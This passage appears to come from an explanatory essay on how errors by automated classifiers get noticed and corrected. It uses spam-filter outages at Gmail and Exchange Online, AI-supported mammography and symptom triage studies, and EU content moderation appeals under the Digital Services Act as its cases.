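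The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a filter gives a group of messages a 95 per cent probability of being spam, but only 80 per cent of them are. At the 9-to-1 ratio, flagging them produces an average loss of 1.8 per message, compared with 0.8 for letting them through. The rule also treats each message separately, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a single bad update will cause the filter to misclassify thousands of them.

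### What the filter learns from its users

An email service can use a person's reports of mistakes to adjust how it filters their later mail, as Gmail does. It can also pool many people's reports to retrain the filter. Penn ISC, the University of Pennsylvania's computing division, asks people to report misflagged messages because the reports help its suppliers improve their filters. The suppliers have to keep doing this as spammers change tactics. Penn uses several filtering services, so its instructions for reporting a false positive start with analysing the message's headers, the technical record of how it was sent and handled.

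These reports underrepresent false positives, because people see the spam in their inbox but see a misfiled legitimate message only if they open the junk folder. The hypothetical filter from earlier missed 10 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged 9 legitimate ones. If recipients look at a third of their junk mail and report half of the mistakes they see, the operator will hear about five of the missed spam messages and only one or two of the misfiled legitimate ones. An operator who took the reports at face value would make the filter stricter, even though it makes the two kinds of error almost equally often. The imbalance is worse when recipients cannot see quarantined mail, and they cannot report errors in mail the server has refused.

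### Gmail delivers its mail unchecked

On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at a high rate for 4 hours and 53 minutes. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), the original fault was a temporary error in a component that analyses incoming messages. Gmail automatically retries after such errors, and this time it made so many retries that they overwhelmed several systems for hours.

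Suppose a spam-filtering service can check 1,000 messages a second and normally receives 900. If it fails briefly and the software retries each failed check three times, the service may face 3,600 requests a second. It cannot keep up, so more checks fail and cause more retries, even after the original fault has gone.

Automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers ten minutes after the trouble began. They added computing capacity, switched off some functions to free up more, and limited the number and rate of retries.

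Meanwhile, mail kept arriving, but affected messages carried a banner warning that Gmail "hasn't scanned this message for spam, unverified senders, or harmful software". Some promotional messages lacked their usual label, and some mail was late, generally by no more than ten minutes. Google reported no lost mail.

Under the threshold rule, unchecked mail should be delivered. Without a score, the best estimate of p is the overall share of spam, and if that is about half, it is well below both 0.9 and 0.99. Holding all mail until the checks recovered would have kept out the spam but delayed legitimate mail by up to five hours. Delivering it mostly added unwanted messages to inboxes, which people already know how to delete, and the messages themselves carried a warning. Anyone relying on Google's public status page would have had to wait three and a half hours from the start of the problem for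 the first notice.

Some of the harm was harder to undo. Users reported that late messages had caused trouble with two-factor logins, according to Engadget's *Google says it's fixed the Gmail issue that led to flooded inboxes* (2026). Such logins often depend on an emailed code that expires within minutes. A banner also cannot recover a password already typed into a fake website. Google did not say how many harmful messages got through or how many people acted on them, so "largely absorbed" is a fair description only if few people did.

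### Exchange Online hides legitimate mail

Microsoft has several times had the opposite problem, with legitimate mail flagged as spam. In April 2025, one of Exchange Online's machine-learning models began flagging Adobe's emails because they resembled spam. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that this lasted a little over two days, ending on 24 April. The next day, users noticed that Exchange Online was flagging mail from Gmail accounts. Microsoft also traced this incident, EX1064599, to a machine-learning model, and had restored the previous version by 1 May, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025). Some of the mail went to quarantine and some apparently to junk folders, where recipients could find it. Microsoft said administrators may have been able to write rules to let Gmail messages through.

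They had less control in February 2026. Microsoft had updated a rule that checks web links in messages to catch more sophisticated phishing, and the rule started quarantining legitimate mail. The incident lasted seven and a half days, from 00:26 UTC on 5 February to 14:00 on 12 February, according to Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026). In its preliminary post-incident report, Microsoft blamed a logic error in a system that detects new phishing campaigns aimed at stealing login details, according to the news summary *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026). The system had flagged thousands of legitimate links, which also stopped people opening them in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service. Microsoft did not disclose how many users were affected.

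Few of them could have known about it. Microsoft posted its first notice about 15 hours after the start, and only certain administrators could read such notices, according to a reply on Microsoft's support forum (Microsoft Learn, *I cannot send or receive emails or view my outlook*, 2026). Some organisations republished the notices, as Hiroshima University did in *M365 Service Status* (2026), but a person waiting for a contract had no particular reason to look there. Administrators also received false warnings that someone had clicked on a malicious link. An administrator who treated such a warning as separate evidence would have become more confident that the quarantined mail was dangerous.

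Putting things right took most of the week. IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's updates:

- **5 February:** Microsoft adds the affected links to an allow list, which should stop new mistakes.
- **6 February:** It is releasing quarantined messages and looking for ways to do so faster.
- **7 February:** Some customers report newly quarantined mail, so the allow list has not fully worked.
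- **9 February:** A fault in unblocking some links holds up the release of messages.
- **12 February:** Microsoft confirms that the incident is causing no new quarantines, and later that day it finishes releasing the old messages.

According to the post-incident report, further bugs in Microsoft's security signature systems delayed the rollback. Microsoft had ended the 2025 Gmail incident by restoring an earlier model. The February failure lasted longer and was harder to reverse, though its cause was a faulty detection rule rather than a machine-learning model.

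Customers could do little to speed things up. Exchange Online had labelled the messages "High Confidence Phishing", and IBTimes UK reported that this label overrides most of the settings administrators can use to allow trusted senders. The override makes sense when the label is right, because criminals break into trusted accounts, but here it disabled customers' main defence against Microsoft's mistake. Administrators could still review and release messages by hand, but this was slow. Some organisations sent mail by another route or phoned their partners to ask what had arrived.

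A change to the quarantine system may have slowed the work further. Microsoft (2025) had announced that administrators would have to release messages separately for each recipient, starting between January and February 2026. Releasing one supplier's email to 40 employees would then take 40 releases instead of one.

Microsoft eventually said that all the affected messages should have been delivered by then, up to a week late. IBTimes UK suggested that businesses might have missed payment deadlines or contract windows, but it did not identify any that had. Microsoft promised to review how it introduces such rules.

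### Outlook.com turns mail away

Nine months later, a faulty update to Microsoft's spam rules affected its free email service, which includes Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses. From the evening of 6 November 2026 to the morning of 9 November, the service rejected some legitimate mail outright. The trigger appeared to be a missing DMARC record. Heaton reports that the firm DMARKOFF sent a message from a domain without one to 16 mailboxes, and all 16 rejected it. After the firm added the most basic DMARC record, all 16 accepted the same message. Microsoft's published rules require a DMARC record only for domains that send the service more than 5,000 messages a day, but the fault also affected small offices.

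Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* pointed out that checking the junk folder was no help, because the messages had never been delivered. The refusal carried a permanent-error code, so the sending server did not try again. Senders got a bounce message, but it was easy to misread. It cited missing SPF, DKIM and DMARC records, although most of the refused domains seen by the email security firm MailRoute had a working SPF record. The fault was also intermittent, so a sender whose next message got through might have dismissed the bounce as a glitch. Heaton advised businesses to search for bounces and resend any important invoices, quotes and confirmations.

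### How the incidents compare

The five conditions for absorption held to different degrees in the four main incidents:

| Condition | Gmail mail flagged, April–May 2025 | Gmail checks fail, January 2026 | Exchange link rule, February 2026 | Outlook.com refusals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed in time | Partly; more easily in junk folders | Yes | Not by most recipients | By senders who read their bounces |
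| Limited harm | Probably, for most mail | Mostly | Not for urgent mail | Not for urgent mail |
| Can be undone | Yes, if found in time | Yes, unless someone had acted on a harmful message | Yes, but up to a week late | Only by resending |
| Nearly independent | No | No | No | No |
| Within correction capacity | Unclear | Not for Google's servers; probably for recipients | No | Probably, for senders who knew |

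The errors shared a cause in every case, including the one that users coped with best. In January, it helped that a huge number of people shared the work of correcting them. In a company with 500 employees, a filter might wrongly flag two messages a day for each of them. If the messages go to junk folders, each employee spends perhaps two minutes finding them. If they go to a quarantine that only the administrator can open, the administrator has 1,000 messages to review each day, which takes nearly 17 hours at a minute each. The administrator also has to guess which ones are legitimate, while an employee would usually recognise the sender's name.

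## Medical triage and screening, where a second look catches errors

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. An emergency department nurse does it in minutes, from partial information, and will misjudge some patients. Over-triage is rating a patient as more urgent than they are, which takes a bed or a doctor's time from someone else. Under-triage is rating a patient as less urgent than they are, so a sick person waits too long or goes home.

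The threshold rule for spam also works for triage, but here a miss is the worse error. If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency visit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5 per cent. The nurse should treat any patient whose chance of having an emergency is higher than that as an emergency. Sending in patients just above the threshold is the right decision even though about 19 in 20 of them will turn out to be fine.

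*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes a test with error limits set in advance: 5 per cent for under-triage of urgent cases, 15 per cent for under-triage of non-urgent cases and 30 per cent for over-triage. To pass, the system needed the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval to fall below the limit. It under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases, or 6.9 per cent, with an upper end of 9.8 per cent, so it failed. Passing would have required under-triaging no more than about 11 of the 406. The system also failed on non-urgent cases, at 18.4 per cent, but its over-triage rate was only 11.0 per cent. A more cautious setting might have under-triaged fewer urgent cases by over-triaging more, while staying within the over-triage limit.

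A service operating at these limits would still send many people to hospital unnecessarily. If 2,000 people asked for advice and 100 had an emergency, it would miss 5 emergencies and over-triage 570 other people. If all 570 went to the emergency department, only one in seven of the people the service sent there would need emergency care.

Emergency departments can tolerate some under-triage because the first rating is provisional. Nurses reassess patients who have waited a while, taking their pulse and blood pressure again. Staff who can see the waiting room may notice that someone has turned grey or stopped answering questions. Doctors tell patients they send home which symptoms should bring them back, a practice clinicians call safety-netting. It relies on the patient to recognise the symptom and act on it.

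### Two readers and an arbiter

In breast screening, a radiologist may read hundreds of mammograms a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Many programmes therefore have two radiologists read each one independently, which European guidelines recommend, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes. If the two disagree about recalling a woman for more tests, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides, which is called arbitration. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists just as new guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

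AI can enter this process at several points. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, it took the place of one of the two radiologists. In another Swedish study, MASAI, it sorted mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two. GEMINI, in Scotland, used it as an extra reader after the ordinary process had finished. In the Spanish AITIC trial, it declared low-risk mammograms normal without any radiologist reading them. The table compares each arrangement with ordinary double reading:

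| Study | Radiologists reading each mammogram | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | One, plus the AI | 4% more | 4% fewer |
| MASAI | One for most, two for the highest risk | 29% more | 8% more, possibly by chance |
| GEMINI, extra reader | Two, then a review if only the AI suggests recall | 10% more | 11% more |
| AITIC | None for two-thirds, two for the rest | 15% more | Nearly 15% more |

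*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools three prospective studies, including ScreenTrustCAD and MASAI, but advises against using the average because the studies addressed different questions. Results from ordinary practice also look favourable. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

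### The MASAI trial

Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

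*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 338 cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 262 among 52,872 screened without it. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the other, so false alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Using AI reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent, from 109,692 to 61,248, or from about 2.07 per woman to 1.15.

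Those results could not show how many cancers each method had missed. To find out, the researchers had to wait two years and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The trial's protocol allowed the AI group's rate to be up to 20 per cent higher, and the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the result passed narrowly. The trial established that radiologists could do 44 per cent less reading without a large increase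 in missed cancers, but not that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%", as AusDoc's headline put it.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. All 76 count towards sensitivity, although many of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening and some might never have caused illness. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, though about half of these were high-grade.

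### How the AI's opinion affects readers

MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's marks while they were reading. A radiologist who sees no mark may look less carefully, so the trial's results reflect any cancers missed for that reason. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area that avoided this problem by hiding the AI's opinion at first. Two people read each mammogram and settled any disagreement as usual. They then saw the AI's opinion only if it suggested recalling a woman they had decided not to recall.

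Reviewers took a second look at 1,345 suggestions from the AI and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration once. The reviewers dismissed 96 per cent of the suggestions, most often because they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, and three of the cancers turned up in those.

Reviewers can also reject correct suggestions. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past mammograms from 50,000 women whose later health was known. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, including disagreements between a radiologist and an AI acting as the second reader. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some correct recalls of women whose cancers doctors found only between screenings or at the next one. A more accurate AI would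 have helped these women only if the arbiters had accepted its recommendation to recall them.

People can also make the opposite mistake and follow an AI that is wrong. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues on overseeing AI, panels shown a model's suggestions did much worse on the questions the model got wrong. The panels were not radiologists, and the effect may be larger or smaller in a clinic. Hiding the AI's opinion until readers have committed to their own protects against this mistake, but readers may still wrongly dismiss a correct suggestion. Neither breast-screening study can show whether readers would lose skill after years of working with AI.

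Keeping the ordinary process in Aberdeen also helped when an error in old computer code stopped 4,992 women's images from reaching the AI. Those women still had two human readers, so they were no worse off than before the study. De Vries and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which the AI replaces the second reader if it agrees with the first that the woman doesn't need to be recalled. Combined with the extra reviews, this would reduce human readings by up to 31 per cent. But if the same fault occurred then, the clinic would suddenly need second readers for thousands of mammograms.

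### When no radiologist looks

AITIC went further than any of these arrangements. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial included 31,301 women in Córdoba and compared two strategies on each woman's images. Under the AI strategy, radiologists would read only about a third of examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The strategy found more cancers overall, but nobody would look at a cancer the software had wrongly placed in the low-risk group. The woman would then depend on noticing a symptom or on her next screening, two years later.

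This arrangement also depends heavily on where the operator sets the threshold for low risk. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers trying Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service had to reset the threshold because the new images differed too much from the earlier ones. In Aberdeen, the AI suggested recall for 14.6 per cent of women, compared with 13.0 per cent in an earlier study at the same site. The vendor had recommended recalibrating it, but there was no time. Because two radiologists read every mammogram, the main consequence was extra reviews. If nobody reads the low-risk group, a shift in the other direction would make the programme miss cancers, and it might learn of the problem only from later diagnoses.

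### AI triage in clinics and emergency departments

There is less evidence on AI triage in clinics than on mammography. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2 to 17 per cent and over-triage rates from 8 to 29 per cent. The lowest under-triage rate may be low because that study counted only errors that could do harm. None of the studies attributed a serious injury or death to AI triage, but they were small. The one with the highest under-triage rate had 877 assessments. Even if researchers had followed up every patient and found no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 290.

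Patients do not always follow the advice either. In one of the studies, 53 per cent of those whom the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or got better, and others may have thought the tool was too cautious. Frequent over-triage can delay treatment if it leads people to ignore urgent advice.

In emergency departments, AI's errors can also be compared with human ones. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage ratings by nurses and two AI models with physicians' ratings for about 1,500 patients. Nurses agreed with the physicians on 53 per cent of patients, ChatGPT 4o on 76 per cent and Grok 3 on 47 per cent. Both models are now old, and the study treated the physicians' ratings as correct, so it measured agreement with physicians rather than what happened to the children.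 Still, a hospital that introduced AI triage would be replacing or assisting a process in which mistakes are already common, and its choice of model would matter a great deal.

The mix of test cases can also make a model look more accurate than it would be in practice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models gave the right advice 89 per cent of the time, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies. A program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50 per cent and missed no emergencies. At a real clinic, where most callers have minor problems, the same program would score far lower and overwhelm the hospital.

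### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload medical records and data from health apps and ask for advice. The next month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first independent safety evaluation of it in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, clinicians wrote 60 short case descriptions, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health each case under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance, or having someone play down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses.

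Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies and over-triaged 65 per cent of non-urgent cases. The tool did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions. Its worst failures involved worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In one asthma case, the response listed early signs of respiratory failure but advised the patient to wait.

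Advice also tended to be less urgent when someone played down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7 according to epocrates. An odds ratio that large would raise a 9 per cent chance of less urgent advice to about 54 per cent. Mount Sinai also reported that a banner offering a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when people described how they intended to harm themselves.

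An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of the tool's "performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that the tool is meant for conversations in which people can answer follow-up questions, and that few users had access to it at the time. The researchers had argued in their paper that the tool was unlikely to do better with the incomplete information ordinary people provide.

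### Where the 52 per cent came from

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the 52 per cent figure to four of the 60 vignettes, the only ones with an unambiguous emergency label. Two were about diabetic ketoacidosis and two about asthma. Each had 16 versions, which gave 64 responses, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of them, 28 of which were about asthma. It therefore under-triaged 88 per cent of the asthma responses and 16 per cent of the diabetic ones, so the combined figure describes neither condition well. The figure also excludes the strokes and allergic reactions that ChatGPT Health handled correctly.

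The original prompt also told the model to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department now, and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave all 60 vignettes to six other models in four formats. On the four emergencies, the results were:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
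| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

In the last format, the models typically told the patient to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a home test showed high ketones. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted all the free-text answers, including their own, to letters. They classified this same-day advice as C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 answers clinically safe. The physician also disagreed with the original study's emergency label for the asthma case, because the patient could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses.

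These results undermine the 52 per cent as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but they do not show that ChatGPT Health is reliable, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. They also withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, because the more faithful replication did not support it in general. When they changed details in the original asthma prompt, Claude Opus recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 versions, while GPT-5.2 did so in all 16. Patients may also act on free-text advice differently from how a physician reads it; for example, someone told to be seen today may wait until after work.

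### Real conversations and later models

Lin reports that in a British trial with 1,298 adults, three chatbots given the full text of ten medical scenarios identified 95 per cent of the conditions and recommended the right action 56 per cent of the time. When members of the public described the same scenarios to the chatbots in their own words, the figures fell to 34 and 44 per cent, no better than for people using an ordinary source such as a search engine. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, reports that a chatbot told one person to go to hospital after they mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had". Another person described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase and was told to take aspirin and stay home. OpenAI replied that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since addressed some of the concerns.

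Later models have done better, though on different tests. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 assessments, or 5.5 per cent, and rated all 23 as needing care within 24 to 48 hours. Of all their errors, 97 per cent were ratings that were too urgent, and they were right about only 20 per cent of the cases that needed care within a week. They reported high confidence in all 23 under-triaged ratings, so asking how sure they were would not have exposed the mistakes.

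ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 high-risk respiratory cases in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, while Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. With so few cases, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 per cent.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, with physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. Other physicians judged that the model missed warning signs or failed to refer people for care less often than the first group did. The comparison used written responses to representative conversations, so it could not show whether people went to hospital when they needed to.

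### When nobody else sees the patient

In MASAI, at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, whatever score the AI gave it. If both the radiologist and the AI missed a cancer, the woman would normally have another screening later. The programme could also count the cancers that appeared between screenings to learn how often it had missed them. If AI under-triages a patient in an emergency department, the nurses there may still notice that the patient is getting worse.

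A person who asks a chatbot about worsening asthma at home may have no clinician to check the answer. If the chatbot tells them to wait, no one takes their pulse an hour later. Over-triage is easier to correct, because someone who goes to hospital unnecessarily meets a nurse who can send them home. Clinicians are therefore most likely to see the less harmful errors, and may never see cases of false reassurance.

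Safety-netting is the main safeguard a chatbot can provide on its own. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave complete safety-netting advice in 73 per cent of the relevant cases, Gemini in 63 per cent and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 50 per cent. Even complete advice works only if a sick and possibly confused person remembers and acts on it.

Some people would get no medical advice without a chatbot. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that a chatbot's advice is much better than nothing, or than what "your second cousin" would say. A chatbot that catches most emergencies helps someone who would otherwise have ignored their symptoms, but it removes a check for someone who would otherwise have called a nurse. Adam Rodman, a physician at Harvard Medical School, discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies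 and recommends using it just before or after a doctor's visit. A doctor is then likely to hear about the symptoms and can correct the chatbot's mistakes.

eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports that OpenAI has since made ChatGPT Health available to adults across the United States. It also reports that a Florida pastor is suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. A lawsuit can bring compensation only if the patient survives or the family knows what the chatbot said. When users upload their medical records, OpenAI could find such errors sooner by checking for emergency admissions soon after the chatbot advised someone to wait.

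## Content moderation, where errors are corrected on appeal

When a social network wrongly removes someone's post, that person usually finds out soon and has a reason to complain. By contrast, someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom may never learn of the mistake. Platforms rely on users' complaints because their staff could not check every removal beforehand, but this corrects only the errors that somebody disputes.

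In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude, in which the nipples were blurred in line with the site's rules. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, reviewed the picture and recommended that Facebook restore it for adults only. Facebook's owner, Meta, put it back in March 2026. The case appears in the Centre's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026.

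### From detection to outside review

The European Union's Digital Services Act has rules for each stage of such a dispute. Platforms find suspect posts by scanning uploads with software and taking reports from users. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), platforms have no general duty to monitor posts, but they must let anyone report illegal content. They must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise. Platforms that moderate with automated tools must publish indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year.

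A platform that decides against a post can delete it, show it to fewer people, stop payments for it or suspend the account. In each case it must give the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement must cover the facts, the law or platform rule involved, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. People who send out deceptive advertising in bulk get no such explanation. In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), so most disputes are about whether a company applied its own rules correctly.

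The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. So does anyone who reported a post that the platform left up, so the complaints system covers false negatives as well as false positives. If a complaint gives good enough grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. The Act exempts small companies from these duties. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop handling complaints from people who keep submitting obviously baseless ones, which leaves more capacity to correct errors for everyone else.

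Software can make the original decision by itself. When a user complains, though, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform must make it "not solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argued that this wording seems to allow people to supervise at a higher level, perhaps by setting the system's thresholds and checking samples of its work, although many readers would take it to mean that a person examines every complaint.

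The two readings differ greatly in cost. Users appealed 165 million decisions in roughly the Act's first two years. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each, the platforms together would have needed about 2,600 full-time reviewers. Companies of this size can afford that, but any that adopted the looser reading would still save a lot of money.

A user who loses an appeal can go to court or take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform bears the costs if it loses. The platform must engage in good faith, but it does not have to follow the body's decision.

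### How many removals are wrong

Meta publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives it as around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram for that quarter.

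At 90 per cent precision, 100 million removals include 10 million mistakes. Yet in the same announcement, Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content. Both statements can be true, because they divide the same errors by different totals. Suppose people publish 20 billion posts and the platform removes 100 million of them:

| Wrong removals | Divided by | Result |
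|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 million removals | 10% |
| 10 million | 20 billion posts | 0.05% |

The 0.05 per cent figure may reassure someone about to post a photograph, but the 10 per cent figure is the relevant one once the photograph has been removed. The smaller figure also falls whenever people post more. If they published another 20 billion harmless posts and the platform left them all up, it would drop to 0.025 per cent, but 10 million people would still wrongly lose a post.

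An appeals department needs to know how many errors there are, and neither percentage gives that number. Meta says people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. If the total were 200 billion, "less than 0.1 per cent" could mean anything up to 200 million wrong removals a quarter.

Precision also leaves out the violations a platform misses, so a company could improve it by removing only the most blatant posts. Meta does not seem to have done that on a large scale, since its estimates of how common violating content is stayed about the same in most categories. On Facebook, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits large language models for the drop. Violent and graphic content became more common on both sites, which Meta attributes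 to world events.

An average over three months can also hide a bad few days. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that increased false positives by more than 100 per cent "during a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Suppose it doubled them for three days. Meta would have made 20 wrong removals for every 90 correct ones instead of 10, and precision on those days would have fallen from 90 to 82 per cent. But the number of wrong removals for the whole quarter would have risen by only about 3 per cent. Since the extra errors had one cause, Meta could in principle have traced the affected posts and restored them without waiting for appeals. It did not disclose how long the bug lasted, how many posts it affected or whether it restored them.

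### What appeals correct

Platforms reversed 30 per cent of those 165 million appealed decisions, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission. That is a lot of correction, and few of those users would have gone to court over a post. It does not follow that 30 per cent of all moderation decisions are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Two invented platforms can have the same reversal rate and very different error rates:

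| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong removals | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 63,000 | 70,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong removals nobody appeals | 73,000 | 270,000 |

On platform A, people are nearly four times as likely to appeal a wrong removal as a correct one. On platform B, one person in ten appeals either way. The table assumes that reviewers decide every appeal correctly, but real reviewers make mistakes. To learn its actual error rate, a platform has to check a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody disputed.

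Outside bodies see a still more selective set of cases. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and about 12,400 were eligible. Where it could look at the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time:

| What the platform had done | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left a reported post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
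| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Three campaigning organisations brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about posts left up. Such groups look for serious violations, but their results still point to a weakness in moderation. The Slovak group digiQ mostly submitted Slovak-language hate speech that automated filters had missed or the platforms had not assessed, and the Centre ruled in digiQ's favour in 84 per cent of the cases it could examine.

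If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre can decide for the user by default, without examining the content. It did so 7,378 times, in 72 per cent of its decisions. Counting these defaults as reversals would give a reversal rate of 88 per cent, but that rate would mostly measure how often platforms failed to send the content.

Correction was weakest for account suspensions, where errors do the most harm. People who lose an account can lose an income or years of photographs, and 44 per cent of eligible disputes came from people trying to get an account back. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent it the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them. In some cases platforms said they could not find the content.

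Winning may not help either. The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and platforms do not consistently tell it whether they have complied. Of the more than 1,000 decisions it made in the three organisations' cases, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The Czech photographer was lucky that Meta could find the disputed picture and was willing to restore it.

### Meta's shift to language models

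Meta had used AI in moderation for years, alongside human reviewers. In December 2025 it reported that a large language model had done better than both its existing software and its reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. It planned to move to such models over the next few years.

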